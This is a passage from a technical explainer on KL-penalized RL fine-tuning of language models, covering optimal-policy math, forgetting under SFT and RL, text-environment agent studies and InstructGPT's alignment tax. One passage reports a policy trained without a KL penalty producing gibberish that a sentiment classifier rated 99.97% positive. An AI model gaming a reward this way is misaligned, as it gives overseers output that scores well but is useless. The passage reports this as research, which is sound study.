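| Reply | Reward | Reference model | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.70 | 0.688 | 0.283 |
| Second | 0 | 0.29 | 0.285 | 0.117 |
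| Third | 1 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.600 |

At β = 1 the reward barely changes the policy. At β = 0.2 the correct reply becomes the most likely one, but the two wrong replies still have 40% of the probability. A policy that always gave the correct reply would earn a reward of 1, but its KL divergence would be 4.61 nats and its penalty 0.92, for a net of 0.08. The policy in the last column earns 0.60 with a penalty of 0.42, for a net of 0.18.

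The first reply stays 2.4 times as probable as the second in every column, because their rewards are equal and both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. When two replies have different rewards, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp(difference/β). For a difference of 1, that factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1 the third reply has a probability of 0.996, and the first two have probabilities of only 0.0032 and 0.0013.

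PPO's clip does not appear in this formula. It limits only how much the policy changes on each batch, so it can alter the speed and path of training but not which policy is best.

### The formula as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, or the strength of the evidence for each reply, and π* is the posterior. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change π*, because Z absorbs it, so we can shift the rewards until none is above zero. Each exp(r/β) is then between 0 and 1, like a probability. In the example at β = 0.2, the shifted rewards of −1, −1 and 0 give likelihoods of 0.0067, 0.0067 and 1, and Bayes' rule gives the last column of the table. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and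 β is 1, the posterior is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

On this reading, training approximates the posterior. It can fail because the reward defines a bad posterior or, separately, because the network and the optimizer don't reach a good one.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their account did not yet explain a pattern that Bai and colleagues had found in training on human feedback: the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. For the best policy, a short calculation gives this pattern if rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Weighting by exp(r/β) then raises the mean reward by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged, at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so

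gain in reward = σ √(2 KL)

The first nat of divergence raises reward by 1.41 standard deviations, and the tenth raises it by only 0.23. The calculation assumes normally distributed rewards and an optimal policy, which may not hold in practice, so it makes the pattern plausible but doesn't fully explain it.

Without the penalty, the objective doesn't depend on the reference model. The best policy puts all its probability on the reply with the highest reward, however unlikely that reply was before training. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. If several replies tie for the highest reward, every distribution over them is equally good, including one that always gives the least likely of them under the original model.

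### How close PPO came to the best policy

Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO with the formula on a task where they knew the exact reward, which was the log-odds that a sentiment classifier gave to a text being positive. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β) to estimate the best reward attainable at each KL divergence. They then trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models to various distances from the reference model.

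After 2 million continuations, the length of the paper's main runs, PPO's reward was well below the estimated best reward at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore describes a limit that PPO can approach, and a run that stops earlier has moved further from the reference model than it needed to for the reward it reached.

The comparison covers only modest divergences from the reference model. At 10 nats, a typical reply from the best policy is about 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the reference model, so samples from the reference model rarely include such replies. PPO's reward kept rising at larger divergences, where the researchers couldn't draw enough samples to estimate the best policy.

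At the other extreme, their policy trained without a penalty wrote gibberish with an average score of about +8.0, which means the classifier gave it a 99.97% probability of being positive. The version with an entropy bonus, which had a target of 30 nats (1.25 per token), also wrote gibberish with an average score of about +8.0. Keeping a policy's entropy high evidently doesn't keep it close to ordinary language, since the policy can spread its probability over nonsense.

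### Why on-policy training may stay close without a penalty

Many reasoning runs use pass-or-fail rewards and no KL penalty, so all policies that always succeed score equally well, however far they are from the starting model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that on-policy training still tends to find a successful policy near the starting model. The paper treats training as repeatedly filtering the model's own replies and refitting the model to those that remain.

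Suppose a program samples replies from a policy p and discards the failures. If S is the set of correct replies and p(S) the chance of success, each correct reply now has a probability of p(y)/p(S). For any distribution q that contains only correct replies,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ filtered p) − log p(S)

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only if q is the filtered distribution. Filtering therefore gives the always-correct distribution closest to p.

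Suppose the second and third replies in the example are now both correct. The starting policy succeeds 30% of the time. Filtering gives the two replies probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033, which is a divergence of 1.20 nats. A policy that always gives the third reply is also always correct, but its divergence is 4.61 nats. SFT would produce this policy if a teacher's examples all used the third reply.

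Even the closest policy that always succeeds can be far from the starting model. A model that starts with a 1% success rate must move at least 4.6 nats in KL divergence to succeed every time, and one that starts at one in a million must move at least 13.8.

In the refitting step, the model is trained on the replies that passed the filter. With rewards of 0 and 1, failed replies contribute nothing to the basic policy gradient, so on average a gradient step points in the same direction as an SFT step on the filtered replies. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change that average. A complete refit would find the policy π, among those the model can represent, that minimizes KL(q ‖ π), where q is the distribution of filtered replies. Filtering and refitting are both projections because each finds the nearest member of a set, but they measure KL divergence in opposite directions. The theorem in *RL's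 Razor* shows that alternating them leads to the always-correct representable policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_0), where π_0 is the starting policy.

The theorem assumes a finite set of replies, a single decision per episode and a reward of 0 or 1. The possible policies must form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from the normalizing term, and every reply must have a nonzero probability. The family must also include a policy that always succeeds. Each refit must be exact, or the refit errors must have a finite sum.

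Two of these conditions conflict if taken literally. When some replies are wrong, a policy that gives every reply a nonzero probability can't always succeed, so training can only approach the limit. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that the policies a neural network can represent don't generally form an exponential family. They offer the theorem as an explanation for a tendency, which they tested separately in experiments on forgetting.

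On-policy sampling doesn't guarantee that training finds the closest policy with the same success rate either. In self-distillation, the model writes its own replies, which determine where it is corrected, but a teacher sets the target for each token. The teacher may be the same model with a worked solution added to its prompt. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that this can move the policy further than necessary for the success rate it reaches.

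### Equally good replies can drift apart

An exact refit multiplies the probabilities of all correct replies by the same factor, so it preserves their ratios. Ordinary policy-gradient training takes small steps on the logits instead, and the difference matters. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the simplest case, with one logit per outcome, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. For two outcomes i and j, the log of the ratio p_i/p_j changes at the rate

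p_i A_i − p_j A_j

where A is the advantage. Equally rewarded outcomes have equal advantages, so while those advantages are positive, the more probable outcome gains on the other.

In the example with two correct replies, the ratio of their probabilities starts at 29 and reaches about 430 if we follow this equation until 99% of replies are correct. The rarer correct reply falls from a probability of 0.010 to 0.0023, although it earned the full reward every time. The policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is then 1.16 nats, and the minimum for any policy with the same success rate is 1.14. Training can therefore stay near the minimum divergence, much as *RL's Razor* predicts, while a rare correct reply loses most of its probability. This loss has little effect on KL(π ‖ π_0) because the reply had little probability at the start.

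The best policy under the KL-penalized objective keeps the original probability ratios among equally rewarded replies. Sinha and colleagues describe collapse onto one outcome as inevitable whatever the regularization, but their conclusion holds for the plain expected reward and not for this objective. Weak regularization may still fail to prevent collapse in practice. On a small two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus ended up almost entirely in one region. Dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group led the policy to cover all four.

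### The two directions of KL and old behaviour

SFT minimizes KL(data ‖ model), or forward KL. By the identity at the start of this topic's derivation, KL-penalized training minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), or reverse KL. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) compares the two objectives in a model with two clusters of outputs, or modes, one for old behaviour and one for new. The model being trained already represents both modes correctly and has to learn only the weight ω, the share of its probability on the old mode.

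If the modes don't overlap, the forward KL for SFT on new data alone is

log [1 / (1 − ω)]

This is 0.69 at ω = 0.5, 0.11 at ω = 0.1 and zero at ω = 0. Every training step lowers ω, because putting probability on the old mode leaves less for the examples. If the modes overlap, some new examples could belong to the old mode, which slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

For reverse KL, the researchers used a target that gives the old mode a share α. The loss is then

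ω log(ω/α) + (1 − ω) log[(1 − ω)/(1 − α)]

and its minimum is at ω = α. With α = 0.5, the loss is 0.37 at ω = 0.1, so training raises the old mode's weight again. The gradient that could distort the old mode itself also becomes exponentially small as the modes move apart.

However, the retention result depends on the target already containing the old behaviour. Reverse KL towards the new data alone would also have its minimum at ω = 0. Conversely, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that when old examples make up a share λ of the SFT data, the best weight on the old mode is exactly λ, so SFT retains it. The contrast between the two methods therefore comes from their targets as well as from the direction of the divergence.

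With a KL penalty towards the reference model, the best policy keeps some of the old behaviour, but how much depends on the reward. Suppose the reference model gives new behaviour a probability of 0.01 and β is 0.2. For the best policy to split its probability evenly between old and new, the new behaviour must earn 0.2 × log 99 = 0.92 more reward than the old. If it earns 2 more than the old, the old behaviour's share falls to 0.4%.

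### How learning a style can cause errors

In the two-mode model, SFT causes forgetting by moving probability away from old outputs. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, found another way it can happen, in which training on correct examples makes a model give wrong answers. In their setup, the model represents each prompt as a vector x and computes the logit of token a as w_a · x. Each of two possible answers can be expressed by several tokens in different styles, such as "4" and "four". A fixed direction in the space of prompts determines which answer is right. The SFT teacher always gives the right answer but uses some styles more often than others, while the reinforcement-learning reward depends only on the answer.

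For the same policy and prompt, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjust the choice between answers in the same direction. Reinforcement learning takes a smaller step, scaled by the probability the policy already gives the right answer. If the policy starts with no preference among the styles of an answer, exact policy gradients change the probabilities of all the styles equally and no preference develops, while SFT makes the tokens the teacher prefers more likely.

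This preference can change the answer because the model outputs the token with the highest logit. Suppose the teacher uses one token for "yes" but six for "no". On prompts that resemble the average prompt of the new task, the "yes" token gets a higher logit than any single "no" token. The model can then answer "yes" on a prompt where "no" is only narrowly right.

The theorem assumes that both methods start from a policy that makes no errors on the old task and has no style preferences. It also assumes that the new task's prompts have a nonzero average, and that the teacher's strongest preference for one answer exceeds its strongest preference for the other. Under these conditions, with gradients averaged over all prompts, SFT makes errors on both tasks early in training, while reinforcement learning makes none. With small enough steps, SFT's errors on both tasks eventually fall to zero.

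In simulations of eight tasks with 25 prompts each, sampling noise caused errors under reinforcement learning too, but fewer than under SFT at every matched learning rate. Removing either the teachers' preferences or the nonzero averages eliminated this difference for averaged gradients.

The result for reinforcement learning depends on the perfectly even start. A pretrained model already prefers some phrasings, and the equation from Sinha and colleagues implies that policy gradients can amplify those preferences even when the reward ignores style. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen the model's own style, though it wouldn't copy a teacher's.

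### Shared parameters, finite samples and long training

Most of these results treat the probabilities of replies to one prompt as if they could change independently of other prompts. In a neural network, an update for a mathematics problem also changes the replies to unrelated questions, and the KL penalty is computed only on the training prompts. *TMS* (2026) shows that if scores lie between 0 and 1, the change in a model's average score on a set of prompts is at most the average of √(2 KL(π ‖ π_0)) over those prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change to 0.2, but above 0.5 nats the bound does not rule out any change. To guarantee that old abilities survive, developers would therefore have to measure a small divergence on prompts that test those abilities. The projection theorem covers only the prompts of the new task, so evidence linking it to forgetting on other tasks has to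 come from experiments.

Averages over a finite batch can differ from the exact averages. If old behaviour has a probability of 1%, a batch of 64 samples contains none of it 53% of the time, and the update then resembles training on new behaviour alone. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan propose drawing a fixed share of each batch from old examples and reweighting them to keep the expected gradient the same. With a share of 10%, the chance of a batch with no old behaviour falls to 0.06%. A batch can also miss rare correct replies, and refitting the policy exactly to a filtered batch without one of them would remove that reply permanently.

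The effect of long training depends on the model. More steps bring PPO closer to the KL-penalized optimum and eventually remove SFT's errors in the linear model, but without a penalty they also widen the gap between equally good replies. The size of the steps matters too, although it doesn't appear in the formulas for the best policy. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) tested this in distillation, where a weaker model learns to match a stronger one's token probabilities. It varied the source of the rollouts, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate independently in two families of language models. The learning rate governed forgetting, while the source of the rollouts was not necessarily central.

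## Experiments with agents trained in text environments

Theory does not determine which abilities a real network keeps when it trains on a new task. Researchers can test this in text environments, which are small simulated worlds that describe each scene in words and accept typed commands. They can change a single word in the environment and see whether the trained agent still succeeds.

### What pretraining contributes

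GLAM, the method Carta and colleagues used to train the 780-million-parameter language model Flan-T5, is the clearest test of what pretraining adds to PPO. Their environment, BabyAI-Text, places the agent in an 8-by-8 room and describes its surroundings in text, for example that a yellow box is two steps left and one step forward. The prompt contains the goal, the last three descriptions and the last two commands. The policy scores the six possible commands as text, and a value head with three hidden layers predicts the return. The agent earns points only for reaching the goal, from 2 to 20 depending on speed. PPO updates the whole network after every 1,280 commands.

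The goals ranged from reaching an object to finding the right key for a locked door, always among eight irrelevant objects. GLAM reached 80% success after 250,000 commands and 90% after about 600,000. The same architecture without pretraining was still below 20% after 1.5 million. A conventional PPO agent, which received the grid as numbers instead of text, had almost reached 40% by then.

The two versions of Flan-T5 differed in their output layers as well as in pretraining. The version without pretraining kept the pretrained token embeddings but chose commands through a new output layer with one number per command. Carta and colleagues tested these differences separately on the simplest task, walking to an object. A pretrained network with the new output layer overtook the networks without pretraining only after about 250,000 commands. A network without pretraining that scored commands as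 text didn't learn at all, possibly because its random output layer covered some 32,000 tokens and training involved fewer than 100 of them. Pretraining therefore helps even when the output layers match, but much of GLAM's speed comes from keeping the pretrained output layer.

Part of the head start was visible before training, when Flan-T5 already gave high probability only to the three movement commands if the goal was to reach an object. Adding useless commands such as "sleep" slowed the other agents but not GLAM. After 50,000 commands, GLAM's lead over the next best agent was close to zero with three commands available and 35 percentage points with nine.

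The average success rate during training overrepresents easy goals, because their episodes are shorter and so more of them are counted. GLAM mastered walking to objects and picking them up, and it improved on goals with two parts, but it never learned to unlock doors reliably.

### New names, new commands and French

After training, Carta and colleagues changed the words and measured success over 1,000 episodes for each of two training runs. The last two rows cover only the task of walking to an object, which the trained agent completed about 80% of the time in English.

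| Change | After PPO | Before PPO | Random commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Object names absent from training | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Invented names and colours | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Synonyms for the commands | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| New goal: pick up two objects in order | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Everything in French | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Only the commands in French | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

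Calling a red key a "faze dax" made almost no difference. The agent had evidently learned to use the descriptions of position whatever the object was called. The paper's text gives a 13% drop for invented words, which doesn't match its table.

That skill also depended on the exact commands used in training. Replacing "go forward" with "move ahead", along with similar substitutions, reduced the model's success rate to 0.12, with a margin of error of 0.12. Carta and colleagues count this as partial transfer because the untrained model scored 0.02, but neither score beats random choice. A policy can do worse than random if it keeps repeating a useless command.

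The French result is little evidence that training damaged the model. The trained model's success rate was 0.02, far below the 0.30 for random choice, but the untrained model scored only 0.03. The mixed case is stronger evidence of harm, because training lowered success from 0.26 to 0.15 when the descriptions stayed in English and only the commands were in French.

### Practice compared with imitation

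Carta and colleagues also compared PPO with imitation learning (supervised fine-tuning on recorded commands) on the task of walking to an object. Each method used 400,000 commands. PPO reached a success rate of 0.82, imitating a scripted bot that always succeeded gave 0.73, and imitating the PPO agent gave 0.69. With invented words, the rates were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.70, in the same order.

PPO probably did better partly because a perfect bot's recordings contain few examples of recovering from a mistake, whereas PPO trains on the situations its own policy gets into. But the training settings also differed. Imitation used a learning rate 500 times as high and made one pass over its data, while PPO made four passes over each batch.

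Carta and colleagues didn't test whether training in the grid world changed Flan-T5's abilities outside it or made new abilities harder to teach. They left both questions to later work.

### Overfitting to the wording of the prompt

Every GLAM prompt had the same layout. Aissi and colleagues tested the effect of changing the layout while keeping the information the same. They wrote four versions of each prompt. One listed the commands, goal, observation and inventory on separate lines, another changed their order, a third put each part in tags, and the last wrote everything as prose. They trained models with PPO for 500,000 steps in BabyAI-Text and in TWC, a household game in which the agent puts misplaced objects where they belong.

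Training on the first version of the prompt raised the success rate of both Flan-T5 models (78 and 780 million parameters) in TWC from at most 45% to above 90%. Changing the prompt version at test time then lowered success by more than 30 points in the worst cases. An agent that had solved a task directly with the familiar layout went back and forth between two commands four times when the prompt presented the same facts in tags. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting.

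The skill partly transferred to the other versions. After the larger Flan-T5 was trained on only one of the four versions, its average score in TWC across all four rose from 0.38 to 0.83. It scored above 0.90 on the version it was trained on, so it must have averaged about 0.8 on the other three, roughly twice its level before training.

To look for a cause, the researchers compared hidden states, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. These are the results for the smaller Flan-T5 in TWC:

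| Measure | Before PPO | PPO on one version | PPO on all four | PPO on one, plus contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, four versions | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Success on a fifth, unseen version | – | – | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Similarity: same layout, different situation | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.907 |
| Similarity: same situation, different layout | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.371 | 0.806 |

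Before training, the hidden states already grouped prompts by layout and hardly distinguished situations, and PPO barely changed this pattern. Grouping by layout doesn't prevent good performance. In TWC, a model trained with PPO on all four prompt versions succeeded about equally often on each, although the similarities between hidden states stayed the same.

The contrastive loss in the last column changes the hidden states directly. For each pair of situations and pair of layouts, the program minimizes

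max( d(same situation, different layout) − d(different situation, same layout) + 1, 0 )

where d is the squared distance between hidden states. The loss reaches zero once two layouts of one situation are closer together than two situations in one layout, by a margin of at least 1. PPO still collects its episodes with a single layout, so the alternatives cost no extra interaction with the environment, although somebody has to write them. The method didn't always win. In BabyAI-Text, the larger Flan-T5 averaged 0.82 with the contrastive loss and 0.85 after PPO on all four versions.

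Aissi and colleagues also asked the models questions about the household world, such as which of several objects helps with washing clothes. Accuracy was 48.7% before training, 49.0% after PPO on one version and 50.2% after PPO on all four. On questions that required counting objects, accuracy was 8.8% before training, 13.4% after PPO on one version and 25.3% after PPO on all four. They conclude that PPO made only superficial updates. But the reward never depended on answering questions, and an agent can learn which command works without getting better at describing the world. The contrastive loss raised the first score to 63.2% and the counting score to 51.6%. It is unclear why it helped so much with counting, since it trains the model only to match descriptions of the same scene.

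### What a small world can show about a large model

In a text environment with a few commands and known rules, researchers can change one rule and keep everything else the same, which a real website or codebase doesn't allow. Carta and colleagues swapped the effects of "turn left" and "turn right" and changed nothing else, so they could attribute any difference in learning to the swap. GLAM, their agent trained with PPO, did worse at the very start and then learned about as fast as it had without the swap, so PPO can override what pretraining taught a model about a word.

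Extrapolating to large models is harder. Results already vary with size in the range tested, where an 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 learned much less than the 780-million-parameter one. Prompt overfitting persisted in the largest model that Aissi and colleagues tried, Llama 7B, which scored 0.90 on the version of the prompt it was trained on and 0.72 to 0.79 on the others. But these agents choose from a short list of actions instead of writing text, and they train in one world with a tiny vocabulary. Developers of large models mix many tasks and phrasings. The experiments show problems that narrow training can cause, but not how large those problems are after broad training.

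### Values per token and per turn

Recent agents write their reasoning and commands as free-form text over many turns. After each reply, the environment adds text, such as a page of search results. The training program excludes this text from the policy loss because the policy didn't write it, but the text can change the chance of success more than any token in the reply.

Suppose an agent types a search in an online shop, and the critic predicts a 0.5 chance of success at each token. The results include a suitable product, and the prediction rises to 0.8. With one value per token, the one-step errors are zero until the last token of the search, which gets the full +0.3 even if it is only a closing bracket. With one value per turn, the search is a single action, and the +0.3 applies to all its tokens. The difference disappears if γ and λ are both 1, because the final reward then reaches every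 token at full weight.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, argue that estimating a value at every token also makes the critic harder to train, because it has to fit two kinds of steps. Most steps add one token chosen by the policy, but a few add a whole block of text from the environment. Their method estimates the value once per turn, at the last token of the environment's text, and assigns one advantage to the policy's entire reply.

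Estimating values per turn allows λ to be set below 1. The experiments use γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so in a ten-turn episode the final reward reaches the first turn with a weight of 0.35. The version with values per token needed both parameters set to 1 because its episodes run to thousands of steps.

The experiments tested the method on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and some wrong pushes cannot be undone. The table gives average rewards.

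| Environment | Model | GRPO | PPO per token | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The largest contrast is between training with and without a critic. In the long-reasoning case, Li and colleagues tried to keep GRPO, which has no critic, from collapsing by removing the division by the standard deviation and the KL penalty, and by using more varied questions. Only the more varied questions helped, and they only delayed the collapse.

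Turn-PPO improves on ordinary PPO slightly on WebShop and clearly on Sokoban, but the value estimates may not be the only cause. The method also clips each reply as a whole, using the product of its token probability ratios. If each of 200 tokens becomes 0.2% more probable, each token's ratio is 1.002, well below the usual limit of 1.2, but the product is 1.49, so the entire reply stops contributing to the update. Li and colleagues saw much more clipping with Turn-PPO and attribute part of its stability to that clipping.

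### Two value heads on one critic

One advantage per turn can't separate a good decision from a bad one within the same reply. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, therefore put two value heads on one critic. One predicts the return before each reply, and the other predicts it before each token. Both are linear maps on a network that keeps only the first two layers of the pretrained model, out of 28 in the text experiments. The program computes advantages separately for turns and tokens and combines them as

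A = A_turn + α (A_token − average of A_token over the reply)

If a three-token reply has a turn advantage of 0.4 and token advantages of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the token advantages average 0.7, and the combined advantages at α = 1 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. These average 0.4, the value set by the turn head, so the token head only redistributes credit among the tokens.

With γ and λ set to 1 for tokens, as here, each token's advantage is the return minus the predicted value. Subtracting the reply's average advantage cancels the return and leaves a correction equal to the reply's average prediction minus the prediction before the token. The outcome therefore affects the correction only through what the critic has learned. The prediction before a token has no average effect on the gradient, by the earlier argument about baselines, but the average prediction does because it includes predictions made after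 the token. So the correction tends to favour tokens that lead to higher predicted values later in the reply. If the predictions stay flat, as they often did in tests of other critics, the correction is close to zero.

Chen and colleagues kept PPO's standard per-token clipping. The table shows success rates in percent for a 3-billion-parameter model playing Sokoban from images and a 7-billion-parameter model in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory.

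| Method | Sokoban, reward at the end | Sokoban, reward along the way | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| PPO per token | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary PPO comes from turn-level values, and the second head adds 1.5 to 7 points. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, VETTA reached 95.5% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 94.3% for Turn-PPO.

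Tests of the components on WebShop, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, gave less orderly results. The full method scored 72.8%. A critic with only the turn head scored 68.0%, but training both heads and using only the turn advantage gave 59.8%. Adding the two advantages without subtracting the average gave 55.0%. These large differences may be partly due to luck in training. The study's error bars don't measure this, because they come from sampling one trained model several times, not from repeating the training.

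The best α also varied by environment, so the method needs tuning for each one. Raising α from 1 to 3 increased the WebShop result from 59.7% to 73.8% but lowered the ALFWorld result from 91.9% to 79.8%. The small critic is easier to recommend because it cut the critic's computing time by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and success was higher than with all 28 layers.

### Transfer between environments

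By 2026, researchers had begun to investigate the question the GLAM study left open, mostly using GRPO. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. Success in the unfamiliar environments rose by an average of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. Across the 40 combinations of model, training environment and test environment, success rose in 28 and fell in 12.

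Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. Training on questions that require a search engine raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model had learned to write better queries. Training it in BabyAI instead lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's reliance on the list of available commands that BabyAI provides at every step. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

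In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO in one environment at a time, with three runs each, and success in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two studies used different models and some different environments. Some of the losses were also in skills the Llama model had only just acquired. It could barely use WebShop until a short round of reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 34.4%, and training on Sokoban then cut this to 15.0%.

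A supervised warm-up made skills in the environments it covered more durable, but skills in other environments became more fragile. After a warm-up that included WebShop episodes, training on Sokoban lowered WebShop success only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The warm-up did not include Sokoban. Without it, training on WebShop left Sokoban success almost unchanged (12.5% before, 12.8% after), but with it, Sokoban success fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. Liu and colleagues also added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the training episodes. For agents trained on WebShop, this raised ALFWorld success from 10.8% to 17.8% without the warm-up and from 17.0% to 25.8% with it.

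Training in several environments one after another can work well. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent on WebShop and then on a crafting game, its WebShop score went from 86.5 to 86.3, and it did slightly better at the game than an agent trained only on the game. Longer sequences of environments caused more forgetting in ALFWorld and the search task. *ACLArena* (2026) also reports uneven transfer and forgetting when agents are trained in several stages, and attributes this to tasks that change the weights in only partly compatible directions.

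Agents can also forget how to solve tasks in the environment they are training in. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) saved checkpoints while training a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO in five domains. The final checkpoints solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks had each been solved by at least three checkpoints. Some of this gap could arise without forgetting. If an agent always had a 30% chance of solving a task, at least three of ten checkpoints would solve it 62% of the time, but the last checkpoint would solve it only 30% of the time.

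There is less evidence on abilities unrelated to acting in an environment. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on several agent datasets. Most of these datasets improved its scores on reasoning tests, including grade-school mathematics, but all of them lowered its scores on two knowledge tests.

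## General abilities measured before and after training

Studies of agents seldom test abilities unrelated to the environment. Developers of general-purpose models more often do, by running benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) before and after training. OpenAI published an early comparison of this kind for InstructGPT, which it built from GPT-3 using PPO with a separate critic.

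### Which benchmarks fell after PPO

OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that people had written, then ran PPO against a reward model of human preferences. The table compares the 175-billion-parameter versions on prompts that included solved examples, using figures from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The HellaSwag and RTE scores are percentages of correct answers, and the other scores measure overlap with a reference answer.

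| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (a series of questions on one text) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
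| RTE (whether a passage implies a statement) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

After PPO alone, the model scored 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD and 13 below on translation. OpenAI calls such losses an alignment tax, because the training that makes a model follow instructions also makes it worse at other tasks. Supervised training probably caused part of the loss, but the SFT column only roughly shows how much came before PPO, because the model in that column trained for 16 epochs, while the PPO runs started from one that had trained for two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

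Some scores rose after training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 25% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 75% after PPO.

### Pretraining text and a stronger KL penalty

To repair the losses, OpenAI added a term to the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty:

κ · average of log π(z)

Here z is a passage of pretraining text and κ is a constant. The gradient of the new term is the ordinary pretraining gradient, so each update pushes the model towards higher reward while keeping pretraining text probable. A κ of 27.8 worked well at every model size.

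The pretraining mix recovered most of the loss when the prompt contained examples, as the last column of the table shows. It recovered less without examples. On DROP, for instance, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and the model with the pretraining mix 15.2. Labelers liked the replies about as much with the mix as without it, but the mix doubled the training time. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, it also undid much of the gain in truthfulness. PPO without the mix had raised the share of true and informative answers from 19.3% to 52.4%, but with the mix the share was 28.5%.

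Strengthening the KL penalty, a seemingly simpler remedy, did not fully restore scores on SQuAD and DROP at any value tested. OpenAI removed the pretraining text from the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training and raised β, the strength of the penalty, to as much as 2.0, a hundred times the default. Large values of β also cut the reward sharply. The reference model in these runs was GPT-3 itself, so a reference model already damaged by supervised training can't explain the failure. OpenAI concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical. This is likely because the penalty covers only the training prompts, here customers' requests, while pretraining text covers a much wider range.

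### Trade-off curves for SFT and GRPO

InstructGPT's PPO stage came after supervised training, so its results don't show which method causes more forgetting when both are used to teach the same task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT directly with GRPO by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or calls to software tools. GRPO's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT examples were correct solutions by stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

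They then scored each model on six unrelated benchmarks: HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense, TruthfulQA, MMLU for academic knowledge, IFEval for following explicit instructions, and HumanEval for programming.

A method that teaches a model little about the new task usually also causes little forgetting, so comparing one model from each method could be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models per method, varying the learning rate and other settings, and plotted each model's score on the new task against its score on the old benchmarks. The trade-off curve follows the models that no other model beats on one score without doing worse on the other.

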